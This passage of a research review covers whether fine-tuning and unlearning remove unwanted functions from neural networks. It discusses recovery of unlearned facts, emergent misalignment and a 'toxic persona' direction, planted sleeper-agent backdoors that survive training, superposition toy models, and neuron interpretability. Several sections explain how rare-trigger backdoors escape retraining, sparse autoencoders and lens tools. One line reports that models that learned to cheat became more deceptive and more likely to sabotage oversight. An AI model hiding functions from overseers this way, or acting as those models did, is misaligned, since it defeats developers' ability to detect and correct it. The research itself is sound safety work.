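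The experiments used three unlearning methods, mostly on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. Another, called RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity when an unwanted topic comes up. The third trains the model on wrong answers. After each method, retraining restored accuracy on facts learned in the original training, such as the years of historical events, to at least 88% of its original level.

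This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four answers gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, a retrained model that recovered 88% of that would score 70.4% and regain about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the information was still in the model. Even when the team applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge.

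The results differed when the team added new facts to the model, by fine-tuning it on invented people's birth years, before applying the same three methods. After RMU, retraining still recovered most of the birth years. After the other two, it brought accuracy back to less than 35% of the original level. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, those two methods came close to removing the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the facts superficially, which would make them easier to erase.

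The retraining test can miss information if a model hides each fact in a different place, because retraining on some facts would then not reveal the others. To check the test on a case where the information was known to remain, the team stored birth years using only the first half of a model's layers, froze those layers, and ran the unlearning in the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

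Supposedly unlearned material can sometimes be recovered without access to related facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on such material more than tenfold, and that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can therefore undo a suppression by accident, just as the return to normal speech undid the pirate training.

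Developers can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering the original training data produces safeguards that resist later tampering. Other researchers train a network so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a part they can delete.

### One internal direction behind many behaviours

In the cases so far, one particular function was hard to remove by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also change many behaviours at once, including some that never appear in the fine-tuning data. Betley and others showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

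Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using about 6,000 questions per subject. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, and a model fine-tuned on wrong information about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

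To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for directions that had become more active. One of these directions, which the team called the toxic persona, was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary internet text, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

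Adding activity along this direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, though adding a lot also made it less coherent. Subtracting activity made the misaligned models behave better. This almost completely corrected the model trained on insecure code but not the one trained on bad legal advice, so the direction can't fully account for the misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other directions become less active during the harmful fine-tuning, and that reactivating some of these also improves the model's behavior. Subtracting activity along many of them made the original model misbehave only to a limited extent.

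A little further training reversed the effect. When the team fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code, misalignment in its answers to unrelated questions fell to 0% after 30 steps, which used 120 examples. Wang and colleagues also found that harmless data from unrelated subjects could restore good behaviour.

Neither the malicious answers about bank robbery nor the backdoor behaviour appeared in the corrective data. The malicious answers disappeared almost at once, while the backdoor often survived such training. The malicious answers probably disappeared because insecure code and malicious advice depended partly on the same direction, so correcting one also corrected the other. Similarly, changing the useful function of the two-input neuron from the 2023 dispute also changed an unwanted output that never appeared in the data. A backdoor responds to a trigger unrelated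 to ordinary answers, so training on ordinary answers may barely affect it.

Retraining probably didn't remove the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues could make the original, well-behaved GPT-4o give malicious answers by activating the same direction, so the model can behave well with the persona still in it. The model may also need the persona to predict what villains say in stories. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to have made an existing direction more active, and retraining made it less active again. This would explain why 120 examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

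### Planted functions and natural ones

Researchers deliberately inserted every backdoor described here. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, *Sleeper Agents* therefore doesn't show that a model would become deceptive by itself. Someone who believes gradient descent builds only what lowers the loss can accept all these results and still doubt that ordinary training would ever produce a sleeper agent.

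The five properties of gradient descent apply to a network's weights regardless of how the network got them. If gradient descent removed every function that doesn't help with the current task, it would remove planted backdoors too. Some backdoors survived further training, so gradient descent doesn't always remove such functions. These backdoors are much less useful for estimating how long a function that arose naturally would last.

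Planted functions may be unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger's results suggest this, because two of their methods erased the added birth years but not the facts from the original training. Planted functions may also be easier to find. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, argue that the success of tools for inspecting a network's internals depends strongly on how researchers planted the behaviour. If planted functions are easier to remove than natural ones, a backdoor's survival is strong evidence that natural functions could survive too, but its removal is only weak evidence that they would be removed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during a model's original training also survived clean fine-tuning, and persisted more strongly in larger models.

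On the other hand, researchers usually train a backdoor until the model responds to the trigger every time. The Llama replication found that backdoors generally became more persistent with more of this training. An unwanted function that arose by chance and rarely ran would not get this training, so it might be less persistent than a planted backdoor.

Emergent misalignment comes closer to a natural case because nobody trained GPT-4o to recommend bank robbery, but the team had deliberately filled the training data with bad advice. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people instead, broad misalignment appeared only if fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In another test, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage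 oversight.

Training can produce harmful behaviour that is absent from the training examples. In these experiments the behaviour appeared without a trigger in the prompt, which makes it easier for developers to notice and for further training to correct. The same tests would have missed a function that only a rare trigger activates.

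## Toy models: when sharing neurons lowers the loss

In GPT-4o, writing insecure code and giving malicious advice probably depended partly on the same internal direction. Nobody designs networks to combine functions like this, but combining them lowers the loss under some conditions. Researchers have worked out many of these conditions in toy models, which are trained on invented data and are small enough to analyse completely.

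A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions and settle on a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, where a dimension is one of the numbers the layer outputs.

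If a layer of neurons holds more features than it has neurons, some of the neurons must be polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If one neuron outputs the sum of two features and another outputs their difference, both neurons respond to both features. The next layer can still recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting the two outputs, so it could drop one feature and keep the other intact. In superposition, the features overlap, and the next layer can't separate them as cleanly.

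### Storing more features than dimensions

The main model in *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the values of n features, h holds m numbers, with m smaller than n, and W is the table of weights that connects them. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the model uses the same weights to compress x and to reconstruct it. The biases are in b. Each feature's column in W gives its direction in the hidden layer. Unless two features' directions are perpendicular, each feature leaks into the other's output, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

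They vary two properties of the features. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When a feature isn't zero, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Importance, I, is the weight that the loss gives to errors in that feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, overlapping directions never help. The loss then behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ·(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ·(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

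The first term is the loss from leaving features out, and the second, summed over all pairs of different features, is the loss from interference. With two equally important features and one dimension, leaving one feature out gives a loss of 1, while storing both with weights of +1 and −1 gives a loss of 2.

The ReLU makes much of the interference harmless. If only one feature is active and it leaks a negative amount into another output, the ReLU sets that output to zero, which is the right answer. A negative bias can push small positive leaks below zero, so the ReLU removes them too. Most of the remaining errors occur when several features are active at once, which is rare when the features are sparse.

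Elhage and colleagues trained the model, which had two hidden dimensions, on five features of different importance. When the features were usually active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

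To see how the change happens, the team reduced the model to two features and one dimension, then varied the second feature from a tenth as important as the first to ten times as important. The second feature could be left out, share the dimension or have it to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

### A worked example

This smallest case is easy to calculate if each feature is either 0 or 1. Let each be 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and let them share the dimension with weights of +1 and −1. The hidden value is then the first feature minus the second. The first output is the ReLU of the hidden value, and the second is the ReLU of its negative.

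| Active features | Probability | Hidden value | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Sharing causes an error only when both features are active, so the expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature and always guess the mean, p, for the second. The first feature then has no error, and the second has an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

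At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 with a dedicated dimension, more than nine times as much. Sharing gives the lower loss when 2p² is less than p(1 − p), or when p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues work through almost the same example, but they guess 0 for the missing feature. Because 0 is a worse guess than the mean, sharing gives the lower loss up to p = 1/2 in their version.

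The advantage depends entirely on the ReLU. Without it, the shared model would also make an error whenever just one feature was active, and its loss would rise to 2p, or 0.1. Shi and colleagues calculate that even the best linear readout of the shared dimension leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. The two halves add up to p(1 − p), which equals the loss from leaving one feature out.

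The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors in the second feature count a tenth as much, the loss is 1.1p² with sharing and 0.1p(1 − p) with the second feature left out, so sharing is better only when p is below 1/12. A minor feature therefore has to be rarer before the benefit of representing it outweighs its interference with a major one.

### Competition for capacity

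With more features and dimensions, the choice is no longer all or nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They call this its capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the worked example has a capacity of 1/2. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions, so the features have to share a limited total.

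At the lowest possible loss, every feature that shares a dimension gains equally from a little more capacity. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. Some features are so important that they would gain more than this from extra capacity even if they already had a full dimension, so they get one each. Others would gain less than this even from their first bit of capacity, so they get none.

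Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a model whose neurons square their inputs. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, k, which measures how much a quantity varies through rare, large values. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for sparse features. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, features never share. If it is higher, features more important than some cut-off get a full dimension each, those below 2/(k − 1) of the cut-off get none, and those in between share. For example, a feature that is zero on 19 inputs out of 20, and otherwise plus or minus a fixed amount, has a kurtosis of 20, so such features share dimensions if their importance is between about a tenth of the cut-off and the cut-off itself.

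On this account, a function that doesn't reduce the loss gets no capacity as long as some useful feature could still benefit from more. This is consistent with the argument some people made in 2023 that training leaves no room for useless parts. But the calculation applies to a network at the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach, and it doesn't cover networks with capacity left over.

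In larger toy models, the number of features represented depends heavily on the width of the hidden layer. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the model from *Toy Models of Superposition* on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 were active on a typical input. Narrow models still represented some features well and others hardly at all. Wider models represented a larger share of the features, and eventually all of them, with far fewer dimensions than features. The width needed for this grew roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. When some features were more common than others, the common ones were the first to be represented as width increased. A narrow network is therefore likely to leave out rare features that a wide one can keep.

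Weight decay also affects sharing, because every additional feature needs its own weights. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a decay strength near 0.5 came closest to giving each dimension its own feature. Weaker decay could leave features sharing dimensions, and stronger decay could suppress features that the model had room for.

### Sharing by accident

In the examples so far, features shared dimensions because there were too few for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them.

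*Incidental polysemanticity*, a longer report on the work, explains how. The model resembles the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but training also penalises activity in the hidden layer. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero by the same amount, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start.

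Two features can have the same strongest neuron by chance. With n features and m neurons, the probability is 1/m for each pair, and there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) pairs share one. If their weights on that neuron have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference, as in the worked example, and both features keep the neuron. If the signs are the same, each feature activates the other's output, and the resulting errors shrink both weights until at least one of the features loses the neuron.

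Half of the collisions have opposite signs, so a network with n features and m neurons ends up with about n²/(4m) shared neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found the predicted pattern in their experiments. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 25 neurons are shared. Reducing the expected number to one would take 250,000 neurons.

Training therefore separated features that interfered with each other and left the others together, even though most of the neurons were unused. In this model, two features with opposite signs can share a neuron without causing an error because every training example contains only one feature, so gradient descent does not separate them. A reader of the report objected to the assumption of one feature per example and predicted that much less sharing would survive if features sometimes occurred together. The team replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely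 occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect.

They also suggest splitting a shared neuron after training by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. They hoped each copy would take over one feature, but they had not tested this.

### From storing features to computing with them

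These models mostly store features and read them back, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the computation in the models of Elhage and colleagues as largely trivial. A hidden function has to compute something, which is harder to do with shared neurons than storage is. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that must be able to detect any chosen selection of pairs of active features. The number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of pairs that such a network can detect grows no faster than about the square of its width, if its depth and numerical precision are fixed. A hidden function may therefore need more of a network's capacity than a hidden fact. However, the limit applies to a whole family of tasks, and a single function may need very little capacity.

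*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs if later neurons have to detect every pair of active features. When very few features are active at once, bringing the average number of errors close to zero takes about twice as many dimensions as getting all the answers right on almost every input. This is because the answers depend on the same features, so errors tend to cluster, and a rare input can produce many at once.

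Researchers have also looked for computation of this kind in trained networks. An early toy model seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later work traced its advantage to a side effect of the model's design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the side effect. Their 50-neuron network had to output the ReLU of each of 100 features, two of them active on average. Trained with the usual squared error, it computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest.

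When trained on the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served between ten and twelve features. The outputs were about a fifth too small, which limited the leakage between features.

The choice of loss matters because the fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily than the square does. One error of 1 adds about as much to a squared loss as ten errors of 0.3 (1 and 0.9), but about 12 times as much to a fourth-power loss (1 and 0.081). With the fourth power, spreading the error over many features therefore gives a much lower loss than leaving some features out. Every power above 2 that the team tried led to sharing. Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability of the next token, so neither result shows how much they compute with shared neurons.

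### Removing a feature that shares a dimension

When features share a dimension, removing one by ablation also damages the others. In the worked example, deleting the shared dimension to remove the second feature would remove the first as well. Even if the first feature were then estimated by its mean, its expected error would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0475. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured this effect in a model with 16 features and four dimensions, in which features A and B pointed in opposite directions. Deleting B's direction raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

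Gradient descent can remove one feature without deleting the whole dimension, because it adjusts each weight separately. In the worked example, the two features share a hidden number but have their own weights. If the second feature's output no longer counts towards the loss and its weight is −c, the first output is 1 − c when both features are active. The expected error is p²c², and its derivative with respect to c is 2p²c. At p = 0.05 and c = 1 this is 0.005, so gradient descent shrinks the second feature's weight, which reduces the error on the first. Interference can therefore remove an unwanted feature even if the loss doesn't penalise that feature directly.

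Samanta and colleagues found this effect too. They trained their model to stop outputting B while keeping the weights that compress the input fixed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score for detecting B fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Restoring a single bias brought it back to 0.82, so training had only suppressed B. But the fixed weights guaranteed that B's signal would survive. When the team let those weights change at the same rate as the others, B's direction shrank to about 1% of its original length, and restoring the bias no longer helped.

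B's contribution could also weaken when the team applied the loss only to the 15 outputs other than B's. But B wasn't completely erased, since more flexible classifiers still found traces of it in the hidden layer.

This pressure depends on how often the two features occur together. If the first feature is active on 5% of inputs and the unwanted feature on one in a million, the derivative falls from 0.005 to 0.0000001. Like the direct error signal, the pressure is zero for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data, however many neurons the backdoor shares with useful functions.

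In a deeper network, features often share weights as well as neurons, so weakening an unwanted function can also weaken useful ones, as with the two-input neuron from the 2023 dispute. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a training step meant to remove knowledge about one entity also disturbs the model's representations of overlapping entities.

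Further training on new tasks wears away some shared features much more than others. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a series of artificial tasks and tracked the length and overlap of each feature's direction. Features with short directions and a lot of overlap faded fastest, while those with long directions mostly lasted, even when they overlapped heavily with others. This may also explain why more training generally made the Llama backdoors more persistent.

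## The cat-and-car neuron and its 2026 rereading

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but in a trained network they have to work out what each neuron responds to. Some of the best-known evidence that real networks mix unrelated features came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. One of its neurons, labelled 4e:55, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

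Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described the neuron in their 2020 paper *Zoom In*. A later explainer, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, quotes their description of "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Nobody could name anything the three had in common, so the neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons that also detected other things, so that later neurons could recover it. This is called superposition. Experiments with toy models later showed that it can lower the loss when features are sparse. If real networks did this throughout, anyone who inspected neurons one at a time would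 see only mixtures of features, and a hidden function could be spread across thousands of neurons.

### Unmixing neurons with sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people trying to understand a network. Anthropic's researchers had studied a one-layer language model and scored how easily a person could interpret each neuron. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

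The researchers therefore replaced the neurons with features found by a sparse autoencoder, the tool that later picked out the toxic persona in GPT-4o. It is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the activity of the first one through a long list of features, few of which may be active at once. In its basic form:

f = ReLU(A·x + a)

x′ = D·f + d

loss = |x − x′|² + λ·Σ fᵢ

Here x holds the outputs of the neurons and f holds the activities of the features, which usually far outnumber the neurons. Each column of D is one feature's direction, with length fixed at 1. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes feature activity, so training favors directions that can reproduce the neurons' outputs with few features active at a time. Nobody specifies the features in advance. People, or other language models, name them afterwards by looking at the text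 on which each one is active.

Suppose a network has three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 fire together for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Each neuron alone looks polysemantic, but a sparse autoencoder could learn the three pairs as three features and activate the cat feature whenever neurons 1 and 2 fire. If a fourth feature, a dog, uses all three neurons, an input on which every neuron outputs 1 could be a dog, with a feature activity of 1.73, or equal amounts of cat, chair and bread, with activities that add up to 2.12. Both reproduce the neurons' outputs exactly. The sparsity penalty favours the dog because its total activity is lower, even if the picture shows a cat on a chair next to a loaf of bread. The method relies on the assumption that the network uses the simplest mixture, and nothing in the autoencoder's training tests that assumption.

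The first results looked very promising, and Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Enthusiasm had faded by 2025. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, different teams that mapped the same model got different features. Features were also vaguer than their labels suggested. One labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

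An experiment first published in 2025 and revised in 2026 raised a more basic doubt. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet their features scored about as well on the usual quality measures as features from trained models. One explanation is that text already consists of many sparse features, such as particular words, and that random layers largely preserve them. Some features from trained models clearly did reflect learned computation, but the usual scores often didn't distinguish them from the rest. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a feature for anything.

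Sparse autoencoders are also bad at finding rare functions, because leaving out a rare feature hardly raises the average copying error. An autoencoder with a limited number of features will usually use them to represent more common functions, and nothing in its training pushes it to represent a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training text.

### A neuron for V shapes

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron that he had helped to establish. He says the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

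The new reading can be tested on pictures of other objects. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. These cases are better evidence than the label, because anyone who tries hard enough can find something in common between almost any two objects, and "cats and cars" would not have led anyone to expect pool tables.

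Cammarata has since softened the claim slightly. According to the 30 October revision described in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. So the neuron may still help the classifier recognise both.

Cammarata also rejects the old interpretation of the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. Superposition is useful only if a later part of the network reads the stored feature back out, and he found that nothing reads that combination. He says he never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one. This removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition in real networks, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

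His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns one function and then extends it to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, although the first and last inputs look unrelated. Gradient descent could plausibly produce such a chain. When a neuron fires on "diy", it gets a gradient from the errors on that text, which can strengthen its connections to other inputs that tend to appear there. If those inputs call for similar predictions, the neuron can reuse its existing outgoing weights.

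Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because the observer doesn't see what those things have in common. Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on encoded web addresses. The text and addresses turned out to contain "pr" words too, once translated and decoded.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons covered particular cars. This suggests that a network short of neurons uses broader categories rather than packing unrelated things together.

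The toy models couldn't have shown this behaviour because their features were mostly independent, so there were no related features to merge into a broader one. A real network can often save space by merging similar features, and may need superposition much less. If Cammarata is right, an unwanted function that shares neurons with useful ones probably shares them with related functions. A hidden plot would be more likely to share neurons with scheming villains than with car parts. That would make the plot easier to look for, but perhaps no easier to remove, since the model still needs those neurons to write about villains.

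### How many neurons are readable?

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, about nine in ten "neuron poles" do one main job, though many also do minor variations on it. About 7% do two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. In the SwiGLU design that Qwen3 uses, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of weights w by that output and adds the result to the residual stream, so a positive output pushes the stream along w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. The two signs can occur on very different text. It makes sense to count them separately, but the resulting percentage is a share of poles, not neurons. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, 81% of neurons would have one main job on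 both poles, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

News reports misleadingly compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and counted whole neurons. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked how well the description predicted when the neuron would fire. By their most generous measure, 1.7% of the neurons passed. A neuron could fail because it responded to a mix of unrelated things or because the description was poor.

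The fairest comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is about four percentage points. The model's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the whole increase from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as readable. The two figures don't show how much comes from each.

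Even now, a stricter standard can leave very few neurons that count as interpretable. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines every neuron in one layer of a language model and identifies 27 that a person can interpret individually, because they help route the computation. It classifies about 3,040 others as entangled, meaning that they hold distributed knowledge and are hard to interpret individually.

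| Analysis | Model | What counts as readable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | An automated description passes the most generous test | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of poles |
| *Darkness Visible* | One layer of a language model | A clear individual role in routing | 27 neurons, with about 3,040 entangled |

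Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds. Neurons usually respond to more topics when they are weakly active. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included a rough number because early readers wanted one, but he thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. In smaller samples that he examined closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active, though a neuron in that group could still have several related jobs.

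### Testing neurons as units of computation

Other tests of neurons depend less on judging what counts as one meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many units it takes to account for a model's behaviour on a task. It found that circuits needed about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If sparse autoencoders had found the network's real components, a circuit should need far fewer of their features than neurons.

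They traced circuits by using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are here". They also traced circuits for questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

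Even a group of only 100 neurons that controls one behaviour may control others too. The neuron circuits Li and Subramani found also varied from one example to the next, so a small circuit for one sentence doesn't necessarily show which neurons the skill uses in general.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, w. To translate w into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *No Space Like J-Space* explains that the lens measures how a change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many different contexts. Applying the lens to w gives the words that the neuron makes more likely.

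In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to other layers, across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers. Many researchers had thought such comparisons would need a separate translation for each layer.

Shone and Dunlap found, as earlier work had, that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be both distributed and interpretable. But deleting one fact would require changing many neurons, each of which may contribute to other facts.

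The J-lens can miss a rare function because it averages over contexts. Suppose a later part of the network uses a neuron's output in an unusual way only when a trigger is present, and the trigger appears in one context in a million. The unusual effect then makes up about a millionth of the average, so the lens will show the neuron's ordinary meaning.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests both the neurons and their descriptions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like OLMoE, is divided into experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs in the experts selected for each token raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activity, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

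The team then grouped each neuron's strong activity by the circuits involved, looking at which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used it. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a small number. An AI agent wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and another model used the description to predict its behaviour:

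- It could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron.
- For strong activity, it could simulate the neuron's output token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of an ablated neuron's output repaired 73% of the damage that the team considered repairable.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

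These tests partly address the worry that a clever observer can invent a theme for any neuron, since an invented theme would not usually predict the neuron's activity on new text. The tests apply mainly to strong activity, and the team says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The sparsity figure may also be unusual. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed only 7.8% of the neurons in its selected experts. But larger models have many more neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. As models grow, each neuron may become easier to interpret while the computation as a whole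 becomes harder to follow.

The average loss can also rise only slightly when a network fails completely on rare inputs. If zeroing the weak outputs made the loss ten times as high on one token in a million, the average would rise by about 0.0009%. Weak activity can also matter on ordinary inputs. In the GPT-2 model that Lee and colleagues trained to avoid toxic language, much of the suppression came from small changes in neurons that were mostly inactive. A description of each neuron's strongest activity would probably have left out these changes.

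### One meaning and several functions

Shone and Dunlap describe one neuron in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the Gospel writer John. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looks only at the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic, even though its output has one clear meaning.

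The neuron nevertheless takes part in recalling two unrelated facts. Its contribution to the residual stream is

a(x)·w

where a(x) is its activity on input x. The vector w is the same every time, so the output can have a single meaning, but any number of circumstances can make a(x) large, and later layers can use the same output for different purposes. A developer who deleted this neuron to make the model forget a hacking tool could also weaken its knowledge of the Bible, and the model might still remember the tool through other neurons.

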